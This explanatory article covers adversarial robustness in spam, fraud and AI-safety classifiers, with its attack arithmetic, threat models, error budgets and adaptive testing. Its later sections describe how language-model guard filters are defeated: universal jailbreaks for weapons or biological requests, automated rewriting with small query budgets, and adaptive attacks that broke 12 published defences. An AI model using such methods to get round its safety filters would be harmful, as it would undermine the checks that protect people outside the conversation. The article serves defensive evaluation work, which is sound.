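# Adversarial robustness of classifiers for content moderation, fraud detection and AI safety filtering

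## What these classifiers do and how an attacker defeats them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class. Social media platforms use classifiers on posts and images to find abuse, banks use them on payments and accounts to find fraud, and developers of large language models use them on users' requests and the models' answers to block dangerous ones. In each setting, the classifier's basic choice is whether an input is harmful or legitimate, and people whose inputs it labels harmful often have a reason to change them until it labels them legitimate. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps making correct decisions when people try to evade it this way. Research on it began with email spam, and attacks are still easiest to understand on spam filters because the arithmetic is short.

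### Score, threshold and errors

A classifier works on a list of numbers that describe the input, its features. For an email these might record whether each of several thousand words occurs; for a payment, the amount, the hour and the age of the account. From the features the classifier computes one number, the score, which is higher the more the input resembles known harmful ones. It then blocks or flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, each feature $x_i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$, and the classifier flags the input when

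$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > T.$$

A neural network replaces the weighted sum with many layers of computation but still outputs a score. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned general language models into spam filters by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a class, then training the resulting models on 20,000 labelled examples. The smallest filter, with 7.6 million parameters, classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly.

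Accuracy of that sort hides two different errors. The true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, and whatever it lets through is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so whoever sets it is trading misses against false alarms. (How many of the flagged inputs are really harmful also depends on how rare harm is in the traffic.)

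The right threshold follows from what each error costs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked this out for a naive Bayes filter, a linear classifier in which each word's weight is the logarithm of how much likelier the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. They gave every correct decision a value of +1 and every miss a value of −1, and varied the penalty for a false alarm. A filter that maximises expected value should then flag an email when the odds that it is spam exceed

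$$\frac{1 + \text{penalty for a false alarm}}{1 + \text{penalty for a miss}}.$$

With a false-alarm penalty of 10 that is 11/2, or odds of 5.5 to 1. Their test set was the traffic of a linguistics mailing list:

| Penalty for a false alarm | Flag when odds of spam exceed | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail flagged, of 2,412 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.5 | 94 | 2 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 124 | 1 |
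| 1,000 | 500.5 | 165 | 1 |

At the lowest penalty, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is under 0.1%. These figures probably overstate the filter's accuracy, since linguists' discussions look very little like spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set. They thought this rate was somewhat overstated because the volunteers who labelled the mail did so inconsistently.

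### Who pays for each error

Dalvi and colleagues weighted false alarms so heavily because losing a job offer to a spam filter is much worse than receiving one more spam message, a ranking of harms that is specific to spam.

When a moderation classifier misses a threatening post, the post harms the person it threatens and everyone else who sees it. A false alarm removes a post that broke no rule, quite possibly one quoting the abuse to report it. In payments, a missed fraud costs the account holder, the bank or the merchant money, depending on who is liable. A false alarm blocks a genuine customer's card at the till or freezes their account before rent is due.

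Filters on language models are odd in that the user usually wants the harmful output. If a request for help with a weapon gets through, the victims are people outside the conversation, and there could be a great many of them. False alarms affect students, nurses and security engineers who had a good reason to ask. A developer might reasonably decide that a miss on a weapons question is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. The same formula then gives a threshold of 2/101, so the classifier should flag anything with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Few developers could use that threshold for every topic without driving legitimate users away, which is one reason the choice of threshold depends so much on how severe the particular harm is.

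### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $c(x)$ be the classifier's decision on an input $x$ and $y(x)$ its true label. Let $F(x)$ be the feasible set: all the changed versions of $x$ that still serve the attacker and are valid in the real system. Suppose the classifier is right about $x$. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$x' \in F(x), \qquad y(x') = y(x), \qquad c(x') \neq c(x).$$

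The attacker makes a permitted change to an input that flips the classifier's decision but leaves the input's true class the same. Evasion means using such inputs, or any others, to get something harmful past a deployed classifier.

An attack counts as a success only if the true label stays the same. A spammer who deletes the sales pitch will get the email delivered, but it is no longer spam. Researchers have to check for this in experiments. Howe and colleagues designed two of their six classification tasks so that the attack could not change the label, and for the others they inspected a random sample of attacked texts by hand.

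Most of the disagreement is over $F(x)$. Research on images has usually defined it as a small ball around the original, containing every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. Current theory still uses this definition. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of inputs that look identical to the human eye. The definition is mathematically convenient but fits the three uses badly. A fraudster needs the money to arrive, whether or not the payment looks like an earlier one. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny numerical changes to a model's input and don't need to limit themselves to such changes. In *Wild Patterns*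 (2017), Biggio and Roli take the more general view that the application defines the permitted changes. Malware, for instance, must still do its damage after the attacker has rewritten it.

### Why such inputs exist

If a linear classifier has 100 features, each with weight 0.1, an attacker can move an input from 0.3 above the threshold to 0.2 below it by lowering every feature by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, too little to notice, but together they lower it by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

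The changes work because they all shift the classifier's output in the same direction. If the attacker had moved each feature up or down by 0.05 at random, the expected shift would have been zero and a typical shift about 0.05, a tenth of what the deliberate changes produced. This is why a classifier can withstand considerable accidental noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

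Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form. If the largest permitted change to any feature is $\varepsilon$, the average size of a weight is $m$ and there are $n$ features, the attacker can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The change in score therefore grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full range from white to black, which is visible, but people can still read the altered digits.

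Changes to words are coarser, but the sum works the same way. Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each email, choosing the ones whose weights lowered the score most. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. Howe and colleagues measure such results by the attack success rate, the share of inputs the classifier got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. By that measure, adding words succeeded every time and substituting synonyms succeeded about 81% of the time. The number of false alarms did not change, because the spammer never touches legitimate mail, so an operator who watched only complaints from legitimate users would not have noticed the attack.

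The linear argument may not fully explain the failures of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is the main cause, because designers keep networks close to linear to make them easier to train. Their one-step attack, which relies on this linearity, fooled a wide variety of models, and they reported that switching to a more strongly non-linear family, such as radial basis function networks, can significantly reduce the vulnerability. Other researchers have since proposed other explanations; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* cites five from 2018 and 2019 alone. The linear case does show that a classifier with many features and a score that adds them up can fail this way without a bug or an unusual architecture.

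### How attackers find them

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals and can calculate which changes to make. The attacker uses the gradient, a list that gives, for each feature, how fast the classifier's error grows as that feature rises. For a linear classifier, the gradient follows directly from the weights. For a neural network, the attacker computes it with the same procedure that developers use in training, but changes the input instead of the model. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, moving each feature up or down by $\varepsilon$ according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes projected gradient descent as an iterative refinement. This method takes many small steps and pulls the input back into the permitted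 range after each one. It can also restart from several random points and keep the result with the highest error. Text needs an extra stage because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. The attacker uses the gradient to find promising substitutions, tries them and keeps the best.

Few real attackers have the classifier's weights. In a black-box attack they see only its decisions, or perhaps its scores, and learn by trial and error. Lowd and Meek simulated such an attack on a filter that returns only "blocked" or "delivered". The attacker starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, and changes words in the blocked one, one at a time, to match the delivered one. When the decision flips, the last word changed must affect the filter's decision. The attacker then tests other words and discards every unnecessary change. More than half the time, the disguised message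 needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and in the worst case it needed 50% more.

The median attack on the naive Bayes filter took 261,000 test messages with a dictionary of 23,000 words, and about 25,000 with lists of 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and said that an attacker who knew the domain could succeed with far fewer. Even so, limits on testing seem worth having, given how many messages the attacks took. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even when they knew every component of the system.

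Black-box attackers also know more than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli point out that if a malware detector monitors running programs, an attacker has to know at least that, because inserting code that never runs would not affect the detector's decision.

An attacker can avoid most of the queries by training their own classifier on similar data, attacking it with full white-box access, and submitting the resulting inputs to the real target. This works when attacks transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another. Transfer is common but usually partial. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks computed directly on a digit-recognising network made it err 89.4% of the time, while attacks computed on a second network, hardened by training on attacks, made the original err 40.9% of the time. That lower rate, though poor for a laboratory attack, would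 be very good for someone submitting thousands of fraudulent payments.

These attacks all happen after training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes such evasion at deployment from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training. Poisoning requires different defences.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were evading filters before anyone had a theory of evasion, by misspelling telltale words and padding messages with innocent ones. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers moved their text into images in 2005. Filter makers responded by extracting the text from the images, and spammers then obscured the images with noise like that used in CAPTCHAs.

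The 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues was the first to treat this as a game between a filter and a spammer who each know the other's costs. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move brought misses in the word-adding test back down from 481 to 93, with no false alarms, but it had to know exactly how the spammer would choose that move. When the game continued, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Words the spammer had overused lost their value after the filter retrained, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they were useful again. In 2005, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, and instead assumed an attacker who can only query it.

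These were attacks on linear models, and many people expected complex non-linear ones to hold up better. But *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that changes too small for a person to see made leading image classifiers fail, and that the same altered images often fooled networks with other designs or other training data. The paper gave adversarial examples their name and drew so much attention that many later papers date the field from 2014, an error that Biggio and Roli wrote their history partly to correct. NIST counts more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Howe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that more than a decade of this work had yet to produce a reliable defence.

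Much of that effort went into imperceptible changes to images. Far cruder attacks were more likely against the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, and were just as hard to defend against.

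## Setting down the attacker, the permitted errors and the costs

Before testing a classifier, its operator has to decide which attackers it must withstand and how many mistakes are acceptable. The operator describes the attackers in a threat model, a written statement of what they want and know, and what they can change, try and spend. The operator sets the acceptable number of mistakes in an error budget, which depends on how much traffic the classifier handles and how rare harm is in that traffic.

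### Writing the threat model

Most attackers want to evade the classifier, but some want it to flag innocent people or harmless content. A shop might want a bank to decline a rival's customers, and a political group might want a platform to remove its opponents' posts. Researchers have also altered harmless images until guard models (separate classifiers that block dangerous inputs to or outputs from a language model) rejected them. A test that counts only misses won't measure these attacks, so evaluators have to specify the attacker's goal first.

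The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are imprecise. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences. One uses "black-box" for an attacker with no data resembling the target's, and another uses it for an attacker who starts with models already trained for the same task. The review proposes dropping the label and stating, for each component of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero. The components include any preprocessing before the classifier and any rules applied to its score afterwards.

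What the attacker learns from each try also matters, and it could be a score, a decision or almost nothing. Facebook's spam defences, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe them, reveal very little. A post goes through checks for automation, for fake or stolen accounts and for abnormal activity before any classifier processes its content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban, a removal, a CAPTCHA or no immediate response.

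Most research limits the feasible set by mathematical distance, and *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) lists two further unrealistic assumptions: that attackers alter the features directly and that features vary continuously. It is more practical to specify what the change must preserve, such as a spammer's working link or a payment's validity under the payment system's rules.

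Each try takes money, accounts, computing and working time, and carries a risk of getting caught. Researchers usually count queries instead, which can be misleading, as a 2021 contest shows. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors, each of which returned a score. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission records of the four teams that succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries but didn't finish until day 42. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Another team used 9,982 queries, nearly all of them automated and probably with little human effort. The winners had waited to see what their rivals did, so 42 days overstates their labour. Still, counting only queries would rank the slowest team's attack as the least demanding. In *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks,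 Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for counting the time an attack runs on the attacker's own machines.

The table fills in the checklist for one attacker from each of the three uses. The entries are illustrative, and an operator would replace them with evidence from its own logs.

| Question | Spammer on a social network | Criminal with stolen card details | Person seeking weapons instructions from a language model |
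| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What do they want? | Thousands of people to see a link | Goods they can resell | One complete and correct answer |
| What do they know? | The published rules and the fate of their earlier posts | Common spending limits and the fate of earlier payments | Which requests the model refuses, and how similar public guard models behave |
| What does a try tell them? | Little, and often late | Approved or declined, within seconds | Answered or refused, at once |
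| How many tries do they get? | A few per account, on many accounts | A few per card, on many cards | Dozens per account until a ban |
| What must survive a change? | A working link that people want to click | Delivery to an address the criminal can use | The meaning of the request and the accuracy of the answer |
| What does a try cost? | Part of an account's useful life | Often the card | A few minutes, or a small fee for automated rewriting |

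One success is worth far more to an attacker against an AI safety filter than against a content moderation or fraud detection system. A single spam post earns almost nothing and a single fraudulent purchase earns the price of the goods, but a person who has obtained working weapons instructions doesn't need to ask again. An attacker might also find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way to get a language model to answer most harmful requests in a domain, and share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

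Apruzzese and colleagues turn such a table into priorities in three steps. The operator estimates the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attacker's likely benefit against the attacker's cost, combines that likelihood with the damage to estimate the risk, and builds a countermeasure if the risk justifies the expense. An attack tree can help with the first step. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) uses one to map the routes to evasion and marks which preconditions at the ends of the branches an attacker would struggle to meet.

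Some testers assume a stronger attacker than they expect to face. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy give the attacker complete knowledge of the model, though they call such access highly unrealistic. They reason that a defence that works under those conditions should be even more valuable under ordinary ones. This reasoning holds for the attacker's knowledge, but not necessarily for the changes the attacker can make. Their attacker can make only small numerical changes, while a real one with no knowledge of the model might make large, crude changes that the test never covered.

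### The error budget

Suppose a payment network handles 9,990,000 legitimate payments and 10,000 fraudulent ones a day, so 0.1% of payments are fraudulent. A classifier that catches 80% of the fraud with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 8,000 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 8,000/17,990, or 44%. More than half of its alarms are false, even though it flags only one legitimate payment in a thousand.

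The cause is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful. With base rate $\pi$, catch rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When a harm is rarer, a much smaller share of alarms is correct. If one request in 100,000 to a language model is dangerous, a guard model with the same two rates raises 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones per 10 million requests. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, so no developer could ban users on the basis of a single alarm.

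Suppose the fraudsters adapt and the catch rate halves to 40%. True alarms fall to 4,000 while false alarms stay at 9,990, so precision drops to 29%. Missed fraud triples, from 2,000 payments a day to 6,000. The total number of alarms falls by 22%, which someone watching a dashboard could easily mistake for an improvement.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) recommends carefully labelling a random sample of predictions in every deployment, partly because this gives a probable upper limit on how common attacks are. The sample has to be large when harm is rare. In the payment example, 10,000 randomly chosen approved payments would contain about two frauds before the attack and six after it. A network that audited only a few hundred would probably find none in either case and would have to wait for customers to report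 the losses.

### What moving the threshold buys

When the network lowers the threshold, the number of extra false alarms for each additional fraud caught depends on how far the scores of the two groups overlap. Assume, for illustration, that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The rates of 80% and 0.1% then fix the distance between the curves, and the other settings follow:

| False positive rate | Fraud caught, of 10,000 | False alarms a day | Precision |
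| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 5,840 | 999 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 9,990 | 44% |
| 1% | 9,460 | 99,900 | 9% |

Moving from 0.01% to 0.1% adds about four false alarms for each additional fraud caught, which most banks would probably accept. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds about 62, which makes sense only if missing a fraud costs more than 62 times as much as stopping a genuine customer. The network would also need a way to handle 109,000 alarms a day.

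An attack makes the trade-off much worse. If fraudsters lower all their scores enough to halve the share of fraud caught, the network can restore an 80% catch rate only by lowering the threshold until it stops 2.3% of legitimate payments. That means about 230,000 false alarms a day, 23 times as many as before. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so an operator should calculate these figures from its own data, for both attacked and ordinary inputs.

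### Retries, limits and bans

The catch rate describes single inputs, but attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. For a small success rate $p$, an attacker needs roughly $3/p$ tries to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises this number from about 300 to about 3,000. That might stop someone typing by hand, but a script could easily make that many tries.

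Tries are often not independent, and assuming that they are can overstate how many attackers will succeed. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, submitting that input 300 times amounts to one try. Small variations on one trick also tend to fail together. If one attacker in ten has a method that works 10% of the time and the other nine have methods that never work, the average success rate is 1% per try. After 300 tries each, only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded, while an operator who assumed independence would have predicted 95%.

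Feedback has the opposite effect, because attackers learn from failures. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure. The attacker then has a 95% chance of at least one success within 68 tries, compared with about 300 if the chance stayed at 1%. The attacker in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments learned from failures. A success rate measured on first attempts is a poor guide to how often such an attacker will eventually succeed, so the test has to include retries.

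If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, a limit of ten tries per account reduces an attacker's chance of succeeding with one account to 9.6%. But an attacker with 30 accounts has 300 tries, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Some systems instead detect and reject series of similar queries, though *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that attackers could still overcome this defence.

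Bans change the sum in a different way. Let $p$ be the chance that a try succeeds and $b$ the chance that a failed try gets the account closed. An account then achieves a success before it closes with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $b$ at 20%, this is 4.8%. The attacker still needs 100 tries per success on average, the same as without bans, but now also uses about 21 accounts. If an account costs $5, each success costs about $104 in accounts alone. A spammer who earns cents per post would lose money at that price. A fraudster who clears $2,000 per success would still profit, and someone who wants weapons instructions may not care about the money.

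The operator can't raise $b$ to 100%, because false alarms would then close legitimate accounts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who makes 500 payments a year has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in that year, if the errors are independent. A bank therefore needs several alarms, or other evidence, before it closes an account, which gives the attacker more tries.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

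Much evasion research assumes an attacker with plenty of access, skill and patience. Apruzzese and colleagues, most of whom work in industry, argue that attackers of deployed systems rely on simple tactics, so security teams have good reason to spend their money elsewhere. They looked for adversarial examples among 9,174 pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Two of them reviewed about half of these pages to find 100 candidates. All 100 seemed to rely on easy changes to features such as logos, company names and login forms, and phishers have used some of these changes for decades. The team saw no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, though they admit they can't be certain.

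Their method probably favours that result. The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so an attack that made it confidently wrong would not appear. The researchers also chose their candidates by looking at screenshots, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common and work against a commercial product, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent.

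The claim that research gives attackers too much access has better support. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack on 4.1% of their systems and for a black-box attack on 34.6%. About 36% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit. Only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range used by eight of the eleven published black-box attacks in the comparison. Fewer than 5% of the respondents worked in finance or insurance, so the survey is weak evidence about banks. Attacks may also do worse outside the laboratory. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that they are less effective against commercial image classifiers than papers had claimed, because of common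 mistakes in the experiments.

In network intrusion detection, elShehaby and Matrawy go further and call attacks that depend on queries impractical, because outsiders never see the detector's decisions. That argument doesn't apply well to the uses in the table, because a fraudster learns within seconds whether the payment went through, and a language model's refusal is visible at once. elShehaby and Matrawy also found that regular retraining on recent data, with no attacks included, can weaken gradient-based attacks.

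Raff and colleagues make the economic case for measures outside machine learning. A company can require a credit card at sign-up, add hand-written rules or retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. Hardening the model itself costs money and usually lowers its accuracy. In their break-even calculation, they assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that the hardened model makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the cost of training it.

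The answer depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues call unrealistic. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the hardened model's accuracy can fall to 86.3% under the same equation. They recommend against hardening for most companies, but rate black-box evasion as a realistic threat and name banks among the institutions that should worry about it, because the rewards for attackers are so high. In one of their cases, which involved $77 million, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's facial recognition checks, then invoiced the government under the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues point out that in-person registration would have prevented much of this, which is likely true, but it was still a financially motivated evasion attack on a deployed classifier.

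*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients by noting that they can try changes at random and keep the best. Gradients make the search for a successful change more efficient, so a gradient attack gives a rough estimate of what a patient attacker might eventually find.

Language models have also weakened the economic argument. People used to have to write many versions of a text with the same meaning by hand, but a model can now produce them in a few calls. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that its method needs several rounds of calls for each text, which makes it more expensive than reusing one trick, but predicts that the cost will fall. At a hypothetical one cent per rewrite, the 300 tries in the earlier calculation would cost $3.

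Recent experiments also use much smaller query budgets than the ones Grosse and colleagues criticised. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) tests automated rewriting with a budget of ten queries and access only to the final decision. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests a security-alert sorting system against a language-model attacker that receives only the verdict and has at most eight attempts per case. Budgets this small fit within the limits many real services set.

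The two sides are partly answering different questions. Apruzzese and colleagues ask which attacks are common now, while most attack research examines which ones would work if somebody tried. For a spam filter, the first question matters more, since thousands of spammers will use whatever takes the least effort and each success does little harm. A guard model against weapons requests has to meet a harder standard. Its most common attacker may be bored or curious, but the developer still has to plan for the rare one with months to work and a language model to help.

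## Testing a classifier against an attacker who adapts

An operator can estimate a classifier's ordinary accuracy from a few thousand random inputs. Robustness is much harder to measure because it depends on the worst input an attacker could find, and nobody can search every input an attacker could use. Testers instead run the best attacks they have, so a good result may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attacks were weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises designers to try as hard as they can to break a defence once they have finished building it.

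### The test procedure

The tester first uses legitimate inputs to set the threshold so that the false positive rate fits the error budget, then keeps that threshold for the whole test. If the threshold can change, an apparent gain in robustness may come only from extra false alarms, as it would for the payment network in the last section.

The test should include whole families of attacks that the developer did not use in training. A filter trained on misspelled spam will probably catch misspelled messages it has never seen, but that is poor evidence of how well it catches spam reworded with synonyms. Well-known public attacks are also a weak test, because they may already be in the training data.

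Even an unfamiliar attack can fail only because its designers tuned it against other defences. The tester therefore adapts the attacks to the classifier being tested, assuming that the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where designers expect the method to become public and keep only a key secret. They accept a defence that relies on a secret if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it from the system's responses. A new random number drawn for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed secret amount added to every score fails the second, because an attacker who sees the scores can find it by subtraction.

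Adapting an attack takes skilled work. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers read the papers and source code of thirteen published defences, looked for reasons each might fail, and developed attacks to match. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and tests whether AI agents can do the attacking. One agent broke 75% of a set of simplified defences written for teaching but only 13% of real ones, and the best agent on real defences broke 21%. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so automated adaptation probably works better now.

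Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, compare the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. The attack comes after the design is complete, and a later change to the defence calls for a new one. An operator who patches a classifier and reruns only the attacks that worked before has tested the patch only against those it was meant to stop.

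The tester then raises the attack budget until the success rate stops rising. The designers of one defence that Athalye and colleagues examined had tested it with a single gradient step. A longer attack that also averaged out the defence's randomness reduced its accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues argue that testers should not limit the attacker's computing at all, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for a weapons filter but too strict for a spam filter, where small costs per message can make an attack unprofitable. A reasonable compromise is to keep any limit that the operator enforces, such as ten tries per account, and drop any that only reflects the tester's deadline or computing bill.

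When several attacks are available, an input counts as broken if any of them breaks it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30% of inputs, and never on the same ones. An attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%, while the average of the two results is 30%.

For each apparent success, the tester also has to check that the changed input is valid and still serves the attacker. If the target is a language model, the tester has to read the answer too, because the model may appear to comply but provide nothing useful, or the attack may have distorted the request so much that the answer is about something else. Large tests usually use another model to assess the answers, and the results should include that model's error rate.

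The sampling error in a measured attack success rate shrinks as the number of attacks grows. Five successes in 50 attacks is a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. With 500 successes in 5,000 attacks, the interval narrows to between about 9% and 11%.

### Defences that only hinder the search

If the success rate levels off well below 100%, there may be few working attacks left to find, or the search may have got stuck. Some defences make a search get stuck while leaving the classifier as vulnerable as before.

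In the first section, an attacker lowered a linear classifier's score by 0.5 through a hundred tiny changes. Suppose the designer now rounds the score to one decimal place. A very small change to one feature usually doesn't change the rounded score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack can't use it to choose which changes to make. But the same hundred changes still move the score across the threshold, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating the gradient of the unrounded score.

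Athalye and colleagues call this effect an obfuscated gradient. They describe three causes and found a way around each. A defence may include a step, like the rounding, that has no useful gradient. The attacker can then use a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient. If the defence adds randomness, the gradient from one run may be misleading for the next, so the attacker averages it over many random draws. Finally, the defence may pass the input through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. In that case, the attacker can restate the problem so that the long computation is no longer needed.

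They tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team circumvented six of those completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker. Four of the results were:

| Defence for image classifiers | Accuracy under attack, as published | Accuracy under an adapted attack |
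| --- | --- | --- |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Coding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, plus training on attacks | 80% | 30% |
| Using a generative model to clean the image | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |

The rows use different images and different limits on the attacker, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The designers of the random resizing had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Both defences that held up trained the classifier on attacks, and their designers had made more modest claims. The better one still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

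These results are from 2018, but the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues drew from them are still a useful check on any test that uses gradients:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so the white-box attack must be performing badly.
- An attack with no limit on its changes doesn't reach 100% success. It could simply turn the input into a copy of one that the classifier accepts. (The result would no longer be harmful, so this run tests only whether the attack works properly.)
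- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The pixel-coding defence showed the first sign in its designers' own results. Their white-box attack left the classifier 80% accurate, while attacks transferred from another model cut its accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not appear in every case, so a test without them could still be too weak.

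Language-model defences have also failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks to bypass 12 recent defences. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

### Units of robustness

Testers usually report the attack success rate at a stated budget. This rate works well for comparing versions of one classifier but can mislead when two classifiers differ in ordinary accuracy. Suppose classifier A catches 90% of harmful inputs before an attack and 45% during it, while classifier B catches 50% before and 30% during. The attack success rate is 50% for A and 40% for B, so B looks more robust, but under attack B misses 70% of harmful inputs and A misses 55%. The "Resilience Gap" used by the industry group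 MLCommons, which is the difference between a system's safety performance with and without attacks, has the same weakness. An operator should therefore see the catch rate under attack as well as the change.

The number of breaks per thousand attempts is easy to understand, but it depends on who chose the attempts. Adding a thousand attacks that are sure to fail to a pool of a thousand halves the rate without making the classifier any safer.

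Measuring how many hours it takes to break a system takes account of human skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses this measure to compare two leading AI systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert searched each system for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first system and over 7 hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of safeguards, including monitoring classifiers, and to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Even so, its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

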